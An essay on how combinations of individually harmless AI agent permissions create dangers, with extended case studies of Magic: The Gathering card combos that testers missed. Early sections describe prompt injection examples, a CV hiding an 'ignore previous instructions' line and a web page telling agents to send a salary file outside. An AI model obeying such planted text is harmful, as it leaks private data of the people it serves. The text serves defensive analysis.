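# Anticipating dangerous combinations of harmless permissions in AI agents

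## What a dangerous combination of permissions is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses actions and carries them out with tools. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading a file, sending an email or running code. A permission is the right to use a tool, or to use it on particular data. Most useful agents hold several permissions, and developers commonly check them one at a time. These checks can miss harms that require two or more permissions together, each harmless alone. The question of how well developers can predict such combinations before someone exploits them is partly about software and partly about anyone who releases parts for others to combine.

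*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has a file reader, which opens documents on a company's computers, and a web client, which fetches web pages and can also send data to a web address. A reviewer who checks each tool separately approves both, because the file reader sends nothing anywhere and the web client opens no private documents. With both tools, the agent can open an internal document and post its contents to a stranger's server.

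### Where the tools and the instructions come from

An agent works in a loop. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a short description. The model writes a request that names a tool and includes its arguments, which are the inputs the tool needs, such as a file's location for the file reader, or an address and perhaps some text to send there for the web client. Ordinary code around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then picks the next step, so nobody writes out the sequence in advance. Six cyber security agencies from five countries warned in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that agents may chain tools in unanticipated sequences, and that minor errors can grow into major ones along the sequence.

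Many tools come from people who have never met the agent's developer, and the person who wrote a file reader may not know about the web client used alongside it. These tools usually reach the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, created for connecting AI applications to tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this standard. Anthropic's own directory listed over 950 of them in July 2026, according to its *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them automatically, and recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) objects that the protocol encourages users to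 mix tools from different sources.

Agents can also take on skills, which are packaged procedures with their own instructions and tools. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill as a folder holding a file of written instructions and sometimes scripts. The agent loads only each skill's name and description at the start, and opens the full instructions when a task seems to call for them. Anthropic designed skills to be composable, and advises users to audit any skill from a less trusted source by reading its files. That is sensible, but a user who audits one skill learns little about what it makes possible in combination with the others already installed.

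In a prompt injection, an outsider plants text in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This can work because the model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one run of text and only predicts what comes next. Engineers fixed a similar weakness in databases by making the database treat certain input as data, whatever it contains. Language models have no such internal separation between data and instructions, and David C thinks the weakness may never be fully fixed.

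An outsider can exploit a harmless file reader and a harmless web client by planting text where the agent will read it, without needing a password or a flaw in either tool. For example, a user might ask the agent to summarise a supplier's web page that contains a line telling AI assistants to open the salary file and send it to an outside address. If the agent complies, it loads the page with the web client, opens the file with the file reader, and sends the contents out through the web client.

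### Definitions, and some neighbouring faults

A dangerous combination is a set of permissions that allows a harm which no single permission in it allows. A set allows a harm if the harm can happen, however unlikely it is. An agent with the file reader and the web client may run for years without leaking anything, or it may leak by mistake, for instance by pasting a confidential sentence into a web search. Harm can also occur without a leak. Schneider and colleagues also pair a database tool that handles confidential records with a planning tool approved only for less sensitive ones. Once the agent passes confidential records from the database tool to the planning tool, the planning tool is processing them without the required access controls, although nothing has left the organisation.

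If the first agent also has a calculator, its three permissions are still a dangerous combination, but the calculator adds nothing to the danger. A narrower term, minimal unsafe set, describes a dangerous combination that stops being dangerous if any one member is removed. The file reader and the web client form such a set because the agent needs the reader to get private data and the client to send it. One agent can have several minimal unsafe sets. If this agent can also send email, the file reader and the email tool form another, and a developer who removes only the web client leaves the agent able to send private data by email. Some sets have more than two members. Willison's own warning concerns private data, text from outsiders and an outbound channel (any way for an agent to send data outside the organisation or account it serves), and the web client supplies both of the last two.

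The salary file could also reach the same stranger through other faults, which need different fixes. One is an excessive permission, which does harm without being combined with another. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the examples of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asked, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The fix is to narrow the permission. This also reduces the danger of a combination but may not remove it, since the few documents an agent needs can still be worth stealing.

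A dangerous combination also differs from a bug, because both tools work as their makers promised and neither has faulty code to correct. If a file reader confined to one folder opens files elsewhere when someone types the location in an odd way, that is a bug, and a programmer can correct it.

A user can also simply ask for something harmful. The same agencies imagine an insider who tells an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, which an investigator would want. The agent does both, though nobody has planted instructions for it to find. Excessive permissions also play a part in this example, since the agent had far wider write access than patching requires, and real incidents often mix causes in this way. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) draws a related distinction between prompt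 injection and jailbreaking, which usually means inducing a model to violate its safety policies.

Whether a danger counts as a combination of permissions depends somewhat on how the developer divides the agent's capabilities into tools. If a developer merged the file reader and the web client into a single "research" tool, the dangerous combination would become one excessive permission, though the agent could still do exactly the same things. Any count of dangerous combinations therefore applies only to a particular list of tools.

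### The confused deputy

The pattern is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a file in its home directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to files in that directory, which also held the billing records. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the company lost its billing information.

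In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone else. The term comes from Hardy's story of a compiler that had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file.

Hardy then asked, "How can we foresee such problems?", and his answer is not encouraging. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written. It became wrong when someone added the licence, and that person could have noticed only by examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Making the compiler check for forbidden names would not have helped much, because the home directory had no name yet when the code was written, and some users might have good reason to put output there. The staff kept patching the general rules for opening a file until they contained fourteen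 "ands" and "ors". Each new permission opened holes in programs that had been secure, and legitimate programs broke whenever the staff added a restriction.

Hardy's solution was to pass capabilities instead of file names. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A user without permission to write to the billing file would have no such reference to pass.

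With the file reader and the web client, the agent is the deputy, and whoever wrote the poisoned web page is using its authority. The remedy only partly applies here. Hardy's compiler wrote statistics at one point in its code and debugging output at another, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A language model has no such separate points, because the user's request and the stranger's line reach it in the same text, and either may lead to a call to the file reader. David C calls models "inherently confusable" for this reason, and advises designers to focus on limiting what the system can do rather than on keeping every malicious sentence out. Following that advice requires knowing which permissions are unsafe together.

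### How many combinations there are

The obvious way to find dangerous combinations is to check combinations of tools as well as each tool alone. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of tools. For *n* tools, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples.

| Pool | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 15 tools | 105 | 455 |
| 50 tools | 1,225 | 19,600 |
| 2,000 cards (illustrative) | about 2 million | about 1.3 billion |

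Fifty tools is a realistic number. Schneider and colleagues cite a test of 20 open-source agent applications that had 998 tools between them, or about 50 each. At ten minutes a case, one reviewer could check the 105 pairs in a little over two working days. The 1,225 pairs would take five weeks, and the 19,600 triples about a year and a half. A reviewer who spent one second on each triple of cards, working day and night, would need 42 years. Adding a fifty-first tool would create another 50 pairs and 1,225 triples to review. Users also choose from far more tools than any one agent holds. The dataset in *MCP-Flow* (2025) contains 11,536 tools, which make more than 66 million pairs.

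A computer can list 19,600 triples in an instant, but deciding whether a given triple is harmful is slow. That decision requires either a person's judgment or a rule that a person has already written, and the rule covers only the harms its author thought of.

These figures are also too low because they ignore the order in which an agent uses its tools. An agent that reads the salary file and then contacts the stranger can leak the file, but one that contacts the stranger first leaks nothing unless it sends something more after reading the file. Three tools used once each can be ordered in six ways, so the 19,600 triples become 117,600 sequences, and agents often call the same tool many times, which adds more.

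Arguments multiply the cases again. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) announced its July release with a sample call that passes the word "otters" to a tool named "search". The same permission covers calls with any other word. For the web client, the address determines whether text goes to a weather service or to a thief. Hardy's compiler destroyed the billing records because of one argument, a file name.

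Data can also change after a review. A shared document may contain a lunch menu when the reviewer looks at it and salaries a month later, and someone can plant an instruction in a web page that was previously clean.

### Why card games are a useful comparison

Designers of trading card games have faced the same combinatorial problem for decades, largely in public. Richard Garfield created the best known of these games, *Magic: The Gathering*, which Wizards of the Coast has published since 1993. In the company's *The Big Picture*, the game's head designer explains that buyers get pieces to combine as they wish, rather than a whole game. Garfield called the result "a game bigger than the box". Like anyone who publishes an MCP server or a skill, the designers release parts that strangers then combine.

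They also publish some of their mistakes. Garfield wrote about the game's development and playtesting in *The Creation of Magic* (1994). Wizards of the Coast's *State of Design 2025* (2025), the twenty-first yearly review, covers the highlights and lessons of each release. The record is incomplete because the company decides what to discuss, and these reviews deal more with broad design issues than with single cards. Tournament rulings are harder to leave out, since players have to know which cards they may bring.

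A strong combination is not a failure in itself in either field. Much of the pleasure of Magic comes from finding cards that work well together, and an agent that could never pass a file's contents to another tool would be of little use. The designer has to spot the few combinations that go too far among the many that people want.

The cases require some of the game's vocabulary. There are usually two players, each with a deck of cards chosen beforehand, and the text on each card describes what it does. Mana is the resource players spend to play cards. Most of it comes from land cards, and a player may normally put down only one land a turn, so the supply grows slowly and a card's mana cost limits how soon it can be played.

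A combo is two or more cards that do far more together than separately, often because together they remove that limit. For example, one card might return a creature to its owner's hand for free, as often as the player likes, while another produces mana whenever a creature comes into play. If this produces more mana than the player needs to replay the creature, the player can repeat the steps indefinitely and collect unlimited mana.

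A format is a set of rules for which cards players may use together in a tournament. The Standard format allows recent cards, while Modern also allows much older ones. A combo is a problem only in formats that allow all its cards, just as the leak exists only in agents that have both tools. A ban prohibits a card in a particular format, and Wizards of the Coast points out that a card banned in Modern may still be legal in Standard.

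A playtest is a game in which designers try out cards before release. Wizards of the Coast says that one team plays Standard about a year ahead of the public, in an internal league, and meets regularly to discuss what it has learned. Design and testing take about two and a half years, and making and distributing the cards takes another six months. After that, nobody can change the copies people own. If a combination turns out badly, the company can ban a card or issue errata, which are official changes to a card's rules text that players must follow even though their copies still have the old wording.

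## Felidar Guardian and Saheeli Rai, a pair of cards that testers missed

In January 2017 Wizards of the Coast released Felidar Guardian, an unremarkable creature card. Together with Saheeli Rai, a card from the previous set, it let a player produce an unlimited number of attackers and win on the fourth turn. The company's testers missed this combination, although it was about as easy to find as a dangerous combination can be. It needed only two cards, from neighbouring sets that the designers meant people to play together.

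### How the loop works

Saheeli Rai is a planeswalker, a type of card that stays in play and represents an ally. It costs three mana and starts with three loyalty counters. Once a turn, the player who controls it may use one of its abilities, each of which adds or removes counters. One ability removes two counters and copies a creature or artifact the player controls. Creatures normally have to wait a turn before attacking, but the copy can attack at once. It disappears at the end of the turn.

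Felidar Guardian costs four mana, deals 1 damage and takes 4 damage to kill. When it comes into play, its owner may remove another of their permanents from play and return it immediately. A permanent is any card that stays on the table, such as a creature, a land or a planeswalker.

With both cards in play, the loop runs as follows:

1. The player spends two of Saheeli's counters to copy the Guardian.
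2. The copy comes into play, so the player may remove and return a permanent, and chooses Saheeli.
3. The rules treat the returned Saheeli as a new card. It has three counters again, and the player may use its ability again in the same turn.
4. The player makes another copy of the Guardian, and so on.

Each pass uses no mana and adds one more Guardian that can attack immediately. Players usually start with 20 life, so twenty unblocked copies are enough to win, and a player who faces blockers can make more. Saheeli's copying ability has three limits: it uses up most of her counters, it works once a turn, and the copy disappears at the end of the turn. The Guardian gets around the first two by replacing a used Saheeli with a fresh one, and the third doesn't matter if the player wins that turn.

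A player who puts down one land a turn can play Saheeli on turn three and the Guardian on turn four, which gives the opponent a turn in between to attack or destroy Saheeli. In *The Combo*, the professional player Patrick Chapin worried more about turn six. With six lands, a player uses four for the Guardian, then has the Guardian remove and return one of the used lands, which comes back ready to use again. The player now has three usable lands, enough to play Saheeli and win that turn without warning.

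Each card is modest on its own. Saheeli copies one creature for one turn and is left with a single counter. The Guardian mostly lets its owner reuse the effect another card has when it arrives. In *Guardians*, an editor's column on the site Star City Games, Danny West likened it to Glimmerpoint Stag, an older card with a similar effect. But the Guardian returns the removed card immediately, while the Stag returns it only at the end of the turn, too late for the player to use Saheeli again. The loop also depends on the word "permanent", because a Guardian that could return only creatures could not return Saheeli. A reviewer looking at the Guardian alone would have little reason to question either choice of wording.

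Chapin pointed out that the pair was more dangerous because each card was useful on its own. Many combos require a player to fill a deck with cards that are weak until the combo comes together. This one took up so little space that his first deck also held eight cards to remove opposing threats, eight to find the right cards and eight to cancel an opponent's plays.

### How quickly players found it

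Wizards released Saheeli in the set *Kaladesh* in September 2016, and the Guardian in the next set, *Aether Revolt*, on 20 January 2017. Players could read the *Aether Revolt* cards two weeks before the release. Hipsters of the Coast's *Preparing for Aether Revolt* (2017), published on Monday 9 January, says the full list came out the previous Friday. The notes for a web show, Magic Mics (2017), give 11 am as the time for the card list and 2 pm for the "Felidar Combo". West recalled that half a dozen players on the staff of Star City Games recognised the danger within hours. By 8 January Chapin had built several decks around it.

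Chapin could not tell whether Wizards had missed the pair or printed it on purpose, and found the second possibility more disturbing. The suspicion had some basis. Asked that month about the number of combo pieces in the new set, Mark Rosewater, the game's head designer, told a player that combo is something the company should "push at times", and that a set about invention had seemed a good occasion (Rosewater (2017), *Odds & Ends*). But a February column in Hipsters of the Coast (2017) reported that Sam Stoddard, who worked on card development at Wizards, had said publicly that the developers were unaware of the combo. According to MTGGoldfish's *Future Future League*, an essay on the company's testing, Wizards also said that it would not have allowed the combo in Standard had it known, so the failure was in finding the combo rather than in deciding whether to allow it.

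### The Future Future League

Wizards calls its internal test league the Future Future League. MTG Wiki's *Future Future League* traces the name to an earlier Future League, which worked six months ahead. That left enough time to find problems but not to change the cards, so Wizards moved the league another six months ahead.

The League tried to predict what the game would be like in a year, especially the metagame, the mix of decks that people play. It tested each set for about six months. MTGGoldfish describes a group of employees who met a couple of times a week, with a smaller team that spent more time testing. The League was fairly good at predicting the first two weeks after a release, but poor at predicting what happened after the Pro Tour, the professional tournament that came next.

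MTG Wiki doesn't give the number of testers, but it describes "only a few players" and low investment. During work on *Khans of Tarkir*, a 2014 set, Wizards had stretched its testers so thin that for a time effectively nobody was testing Standard. It brought in two contractors to revive the work. One of them, Gerry Thompson, later recalled that the League's best decks for that set were no match for those professionals brought to the Pro Tour after two weeks of preparation.

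The League's job clearly included testing the Guardian with Saheeli, because both cards would be legal in Standard at the same time. In a second *Odds & Ends* column, Rosewater (2017) explained that designers use playtesting to tune how new cards interact with others in Standard, and leave many interactions with much older cards for players to discover.

### Why the testers missed it

Testers could have found this combination without checking all two million or so pairs in a pool of 2,000 cards, so a shortage of testers, though the simplest explanation, seems inadequate. A tester who started from the Guardian had at most 1,999 possible partners to consider, which would take about five and a half hours at ten seconds each. *Aether Revolt* had a little over 180 new cards, so one person could compare every one of them with the whole pool in about a thousand hours, or six months of full-time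 work. That would be tedious but feasible for a company that tests its sets for six months.

How quickly players found the combo also counts against this explanation, though less than critics supposed. MTGGoldfish contrasts six months of testing with the "six seconds" that a leading professional, Willy Edel, needed to see it. But thousands of people were reading the same list that Friday, and only one of them had to notice the combo for the news to spread. West does not say whether the half-dozen players on the staff found it independently. A larger test group would have had a better chance, but a few experienced people asking the right question would probably have been enough.

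The tester Melissa DeTora told Card Kingdom, a card retailer, that most of Wizards' development contractors had come from the Pro Tour, where the company's developers went to recruit. That makes it hard to believe that the testers were not good enough at the game, as MTGGoldfish wondered. Employees cannot enter high-level tournaments, however, and MTGGoldfish's essay more persuasively suggests that they drift towards more casual play after they are hired.

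The League's published decks give some support to the idea that testers were playing with the cards when they should have been trying to break them. MTGGoldfish looked at thirteen decks from the testing of *Kaladesh* and found that only three contained a full set of Smuggler's Copter, while a fourth had two copies. Wizards banned that card in Standard within four months of its release. Of seventeen decks from an earlier set, only one contained Emrakul, the Promised End, which Wizards banned at the same time. This evidence is weak by itself, since Stoddard chose which decks to publish and some cards changed during testing. Stronger evidence is that Wizards knew the Guardian had combo potential, but the combo it described used two Guardians, or a Guardian and a copying card, to repeat the arrival effects of other cards. So somebody had looked for combos with the Guardian, and stopped after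 finding one that was slower and more amusing than the combo with Saheeli Rai.

MTGGoldfish proposed setting aside days for testers to try to do the most absurd thing possible with a single card. For the Guardian, they would ask what the worst thing is that a player could remove and return. Testers may never find the combination in ordinary games, because they won't see the two cards together unless they have already thought of putting Saheeli in the deck.

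An earlier combo makes the testers' miss especially hard to understand. Splinter Twin is a card that a player attaches to a creature. The player can then tap that creature, turning it sideways to show that it has been used for the turn, to make a copy of it that can attack at once. Deceiver Exarch is a creature that can untap another card in play when it arrives. If Splinter Twin is attached to an Exarch, the player can tap the Exarch to make a copy, and the copy can untap the original, which can then be tapped to make another copy.

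| Part of the loop | Splinter Twin and Deceiver Exarch | Saheeli Rai and Felidar Guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Source of copies that can attack at once | The Exarch, with Splinter Twin attached | Saheeli |
| What normally prevents a second copy that turn | The player has tapped the Exarch | The player has used Saheeli's ability |
| What each new copy does on arrival | Untaps the original Exarch | Removes and returns Saheeli |
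| Damage dealt by each copy | 1 | 1 |

Chapin called the new pair "so much just the Splinter Twin plus Deceiver Exarch experience". Wizards had good reason to remember the old pair, because Wizards banned Splinter Twin in Modern in January 2016. MTGGoldfish notes that the League was testing *Aether Revolt* at about that time.

The two combos look different because one untaps a creature and the other removes and returns a planeswalker. A tester who remembered the danger as coming from cards that untap things would therefore have approved the Guardian. A more general and useful lesson is to be careful when a copying effect can create something that lets the effect be used again. A tester who applied that lesson could have found Saheeli by listing the few cards in Standard that copy creatures.

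The best explanation therefore seems to be that the testers didn't connect the Guardian with Splinter Twin, partly because nobody had the job of looking for the worst case. This is still a guess, and the Hipsters of the Coast column raised the possibility that Wizards had changed a card at the last minute, in which case the testers may never have seen the final version.

### The argument over waiting

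On 9 January, before the Guardian had gone on sale, Wizards banned three other cards in Standard, the first bans there since 2011. It then left the new combo alone for three months. Early results gave it some reason to wait. The February column in Hipsters of the Coast ranked the Saheeli deck among the best but did not consider it dominant, and the aggressive Mardu Vehicles decks were particularly good against it. By March, Ross Merriam was writing in *In Defense Of Planeswalkers* that Mardu decks and the combo had held a "stranglehold" on Standard for weeks.

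Wizards of the Coast's *April 24, 2017, Banned and Restricted Announcement* (2017) again banned nothing in Standard, but it named the two cards and said that the company was watching them. A new set with strong cards, *Amonkhet*, was about to arrive, and Aaron Forsythe, the senior design director, did not want to ban something that might turn out not to be a problem, or to create a worse problem through lack of information. Forsythe did not say what the worse problem would be, but one possibility is that Mardu Vehicles, which Wizards was also watching, would have dominated once its main rival was gone. Forsythe planned to look again a few weeks after the next Pro Tour.

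Two days later Wizards reversed the decision and banned the Guardian, effective 27 April on Magic Online, the digital version of the game, and 28 April everywhere else. In an addendum, which Ullman (2017) reprinted in *Felidar Guardian Added to Standard Banned List*, Forsythe explained that the company had wanted to take "one and only one action" to correct Standard but changed its plan after seeing new data. PC Gamer explains that Magic Online normally received new cards up to two weeks after the first events with printed ones. This time Wizards released *Amonkhet* online on the Monday, four days before its official launch, and learned in two days what it had expected to learn in a few weeks. The combo was winning more often than before, and Mardu Vehicles had fallen behind.

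The most often repeated figure about the case also comes from the addendum. The combo made up about 40% of the decks that had won at least four of their five matches in online Standard leagues since Monday. Kotaku reported this as 40% of all league decks, but a deck that wins more often than average makes up a larger share of the most successful decks than of all decks. The figure still shows that the new set had not kept the combo in check. Forsythe conceded that "we shouldn't let combos like Saheeli-Felidar get out the door", and promised changes to internal testing without saying what had gone wrong.

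West asked why Wizards had needed three more days of data "to confirm what was already known". He also asked how many people, relying on the first announcement, had bought the deck on Monday or Tuesday to play in a large tournament that weekend. Brad Nelson, a professional player, had already finished a long guide to the deck for readers travelling to the event. The ban made the guide worthless the day before publication. In *Missed Opportunities*, Nelson treated the episode as one of several failures of communication. In *The Cat Came Back*, another Star City Games writer thought Wizards had been wrong to pass up every earlier opportunity for a ban.

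West's "already known" covers two different predictions. Players knew in January that the loop existed and was strong, but they could not know how much of Standard it would take over, because that depended on which other decks people chose and what the next set contained. Chapin was careful on this point in January, saying that the combo was beatable but that everyone would have to build decks with it in mind, which is roughly what happened for much of the season. Wizards was entitled to some uncertainty about *Amonkhet*, but its position was weaker when it came to the consequences of being wrong. The Guardian was a minor card worth about fifty cents, so players would have lost little beyond the combo deck itself from an unnecessary ban, while they lost money, preparation and trust from a late one.

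In October 2019, Wizards launched a format called Pioneer with both cards legal. It knew about the combo but again waited for data, and it banned the Guardian after 14 days, according to the forum user StopShot (2019) in *Pioneer*. Wizards was reviewing the new format every week, so waiting did much less harm than it had when months could pass between announcements. StopShot argued that Wizards should have banned Saheeli instead, so that people could explore what else the Guardian could do. Either ban would have broken the loop, because the two cards form the equivalent of a minimal unsafe set, so the choice depended on which card players would miss more.

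### What Play Design was meant to change

In June 2017, six weeks after the ban, Wizards introduced a team called Play Design. The Guardian was one reason among others. Rosewater wrote in Wizards of the Coast's *Vision Design, Set Design, and Play Design* that the company had not spent enough time on the tournament environment, and that "problem cards were getting through that we should have caught". Play Design's manager, Dan Burdick, told Tang (2017) on the podcast *Kitchen Table Magic* that many people had previously shared responsibility for healthy tournaments without a clear leader or process.

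The Future Future League continued, and everyone in Play Design was a member. Burdick named eight people on the new team besides himself, including two contractors. Some had come straight from professional play. He said one contractor began each day by thinking up a deck to test, sometimes the "most broken" one he could imagine. This was close to the deliberate attack on new cards that MTGGoldfish had asked for.

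Play Design also joined the process earlier. Under the new schedule, it spent three months on each set. For the first two months, it worked alongside the designers who were finishing the cards. In the third, it could still adjust numbers after those designers had handed the set over. Its members also sat on the design teams, so they could object to an idea before much else depended on it.

Burdick told Hipsters of the Coast (2017) that "you can never be exact", since even a perfect analysis of the cards would not show which decks the public would try first. Part of the plan was therefore to put more general answers into Standard. Pithing Needle, an old card, lets a player name another card and shut off most of its abilities. It would have stopped Saheeli without any tester having to foresee the combo. Such cards are only a partial defence. Chapin had listed several answers to the combo in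 January, including a one-mana spell that could destroy Saheeli in the middle of the loop, but the deck still prospered.

Wizards works far ahead of release, so Play Design's influence reached players slowly. Its members contributed to *Dominaria*, released in 2018, but the first set to receive their full attention came out in 2019. *Throne of Eldraine*, released in October 2019, was the first set they had advised on from the earliest design stage. It contained Oko, a card whose strength they badly underestimated.

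## Skullclamp, Oko and Nadu, cards changed after they were tested

The testers of Felidar Guardian had probably played with the card but overlooked a partner for it. Nobody at Wizards of the Coast played a single game with the printed text of Nadu, Winged Wisdom, a creature from *Modern Horizons 3*, a 2024 set made for the Modern format. On the day Nadu was banned, Wizards published an account of the mistake by Michael Majors, the set's lead designer.

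### The meeting that changed Nadu

For almost all of the set's development, Nadu had two abilities besides flying. One let its owner play creatures and other permanents during an opponent's turn. The other gave its owner the top card of their deck each time an opponent targeted one of the owner's cards, which discouraged opponents from doing so. Targeting a card means choosing it for a spell or ability to affect, for instance when aiming a removal spell at a creature.

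A small group of contractors and a few play designers tested the set in a sprint that was shorter but more concentrated than the Future Future League's work on Standard. They found this Nadu useful against decks full of removal, but nobody thought it was more than a supporting card.

After the sprint, people from various departments reviewed the whole set in a series of last-minute meetings, as they do for every release. In one, they raised serious concerns about the first ability because of Commander, a mostly casual format and the most popular way to play with printed cards. Majors removed the ability. It was then unclear who would want the card, so Majors rewrote the other ability to give Commander players something to build a deck around. It was too late to playtest the new text, and neither Majors nor the last group of colleagues who saw it noticed the problem.

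| | Nadu as tested | Nadu as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and size | Three mana, deals 3 damage, takes 4 to kill | The same |
| Playing permanents in an opponent's turn | Allowed | Not allowed |
| What earns a card | An opponent targets one of the owner's permanents | Anyone, including the owner, targets one of the owner's creatures |
| Limit | None | Twice a turn for each creature |
| Reward | The top card of the deck, which goes into play if it is a land and otherwise into the owner's hand | The same |

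The crucial change removed the words "an opponent controls". Opponents had been able to deny Nadu's owner the reward by aiming their spells elsewhere, but after the change the owner could collect it by targeting their own creatures.

The new limit applies to each creature separately, so a player with six creatures can collect twelve cards a turn. Some players wondered whether Wizards had misplaced the quotation marks, since moving them could have limited the player to two cards a turn in total. Majors said the explanation was simpler. He had not understood the risk, and the whole text would have changed if he had. The problem did not come from trying to make Nadu as strong as possible and slightly overshooting.

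### How a free ability draws the deck

Shuko is a piece of equipment, a type of card that a player attaches to a creature by paying a cost. Attaching it means targeting the creature. Shuko costs nothing to attach and adds only 1 to the damage the creature deals, so moving it around all day would normally achieve very little. With the printed Nadu in play, it works like this:

1. The player attaches Shuko to a creature for no mana, which targets the creature and earns the top card of the deck.
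2. The player attaches Shuko to the same creature again, which the rules allow, and gets a second card.
3. The player moves Shuko to the next creature and does the same.
4. Any lands among the cards go straight into play, where they provide mana for the creatures the player has drawn. Each new creature is worth two more cards.

This can run through a deck when combined with another card in the set, Springheart Nantuko, which can make a new creature whenever its owner puts a land into play. If two-fifths of the deck is land, the two cards gained from each creature include 0.8 lands on average, and those lands make 0.8 new creatures. The new creatures lead to more in turn, so the average total from one starting creature is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …, or 5 creatures and 10 cards. A player who starts with four creatures can expect about 40 cards, even without playing any of the creatures drawn. Modern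 decks usually have 60 cards, and the player has already drawn some of them.

None of this works with the tested text, because the player attaching Shuko is not an opponent. A tester who put Shuko and the old Nadu in one deck would have correctly concluded that the pair was harmless.

Players spotted the danger while Wizards was still previewing the set. They also found a second card that enabled the combo, Outrider en-Kor, a creature with a free targeting ability. But they took longer to learn how strong the combo was. Majors recalled that before the Pro Tour, the deck was clearly good but did not obviously need a ban. Many early versions were fragile, or relied on Thassa's Oracle, a card that can win the game for a player who has drawn their whole deck but is otherwise weak.

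The professionals removed the Oracle and instead used Nantuko and another creature, Endurance, in a complicated loop that produced effectively unlimited mana and could overcome almost any defence. Their decks had a 59% win rate at the Pro Tour, where the average across all decks must be 50%. Cards Realm's *Mark Rosewater shares his thoughts on the Nadu controversy* reports that Nadu decks took five of the top eight places and that the combo could take ten minutes or more to finish. These long turns also counted against the card. On Magic Online, where each player has a clock, the full loop was impractical and the deck did less well.

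Wizards of the Coast (2024) banned Nadu in Modern on 26 August. The company had considered its June announcement too close to the Pro Tour to change Modern, and it then kept to its published schedule, although it admitted that a ban in late July would have been better. Majors explained that banning Shuko or the Outrider instead would not have been enough, because players could have switched to Lightning Greaves, another piece of equipment they can attach without spending mana. Nadu formed a separate dangerous pair with each of these cards, so only a ban on Nadu could break all the pairs at once.

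### What the designer knew

Majors did not know that Shuko was powerful with Nadu, but admitted to having been aware of not fully understanding "the implications of Nadu's text box". That awareness could have prevented the mistake even if nobody had thought of Shuko. A designer who cannot name a danger may still notice that they cannot explain what a card's text allows, and can then ask for help or choose different text.

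Majors described two changes to the process. The first is to get feedback from every relevant group while there is still time to act on it. For *Modern Horizons 3*, the people who could demand changes did much of their checking after the contractors had finished, and their feedback led to a flawed redesign of Nadu that nobody tested. Majors believed that things would have gone better if the contractors had seen the final Nadu while they were still testing. That is easy to believe, given how quickly players found the combination with Shuko.

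The second change is for Majors to be more conservative when the consequences of a card's text remain unclear, and to encourage others to do the same. That means seeking more opinions and, if those don't settle the question, choosing a design that people understand better. This seems the more useful of the two changes because it still applies when a schedule slips. But it depends on designers recognising when they are unsure, and the people who last looked at Nadu may not have felt unsure.

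### Skullclamp and the memo that nobody sent

MTG Rocks compared Nadu with Skullclamp, an equipment card from the set *Darksteel* that Wizards had also changed late, twenty years earlier. Aaron Forsythe, who later announced the Guardian ban, explained that mistake in *Skullclamp, We Hardly Knew Ye*, published a few days after the card was banned in 2004. Card Kingdom's *On This Date in Magic History* summarises the article, and MTGGoldfish's *Evolution of Magic* traces the card through four versions. In the table, +1/+2 means the creature deals 1 more damage and takes 2 more damage to kill.

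| Version | Mana to play | Mana to attach | Bonus | When the owner draws two cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2 | None | The creature dies |
| Second | 3 | 2 | +1/+2 | The owner sacrifices the creature |
| Third | 3 | 2 | +1/+2 | The creature dies |
| Printed | 1 | 1 | +1/−1 | The creature dies |

Nobody playtested the third version of Skullclamp. Equipment was new to the game and Wizards wanted players to like it, so about a month before printing the company decided to strengthen the equipment in the set. After the change, Skullclamp needed much less mana. Cards Realm's *The History of Standard's Banlist* gives the earlier bonus as +1/+1 and says the designers changed it to +1/−1 to make the card slightly worse.

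The change had the opposite effect. A creature that 1 damage would kill dies as soon as its owner attaches the printed Skullclamp, so the owner can pay one mana to draw two cards whenever they like. The earlier bonus made the creature harder to kill, so the owner usually had to wait for an opponent to kill it. The condition for drawing cards was the same in both versions, but the printed version let the owner make it happen. Nadu's designer gave the card's owner the same kind of control by changing the condition itself.

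Skullclamp was close to being too strong on its own, since small creatures are so common that almost any deck could include some. It also combined well with particular cards. In Goblin decks, players used Skirk Prospector to sacrifice one Goblin for mana, then used the mana to attach Skullclamp to another. The card came out on 6 February 2004, and Face to Face Games' *Ancestral Memories* dates the Standard ban to 1 June. To justify the ban, Forsythe pointed to 16 leading decks from the German nationals and the Ohio regionals, which together contained 58 copies of Skullclamp out of a possible 64, at four per deck.

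Wizards had less excuse with Skullclamp than with Nadu, because a month of testing remained. Forsythe called the failure to test the new version a major oversight. In his account of the usual procedure, reproduced by Star City Games, testers often received a memo about changes that would affect their work and were urged to try the new cards. Nobody sent a memo about Skullclamp. MTGGoldfish thinks the developers were so used to the card being unplayable that they could not see how strong it had become.

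The memo depended on someone recognising that a change mattered before asking others to test it. A person who thinks a change is trivial will not send the memo, so the procedure was least likely to work for changes whose effects nobody had noticed.

### Oko, a card that needed no partner

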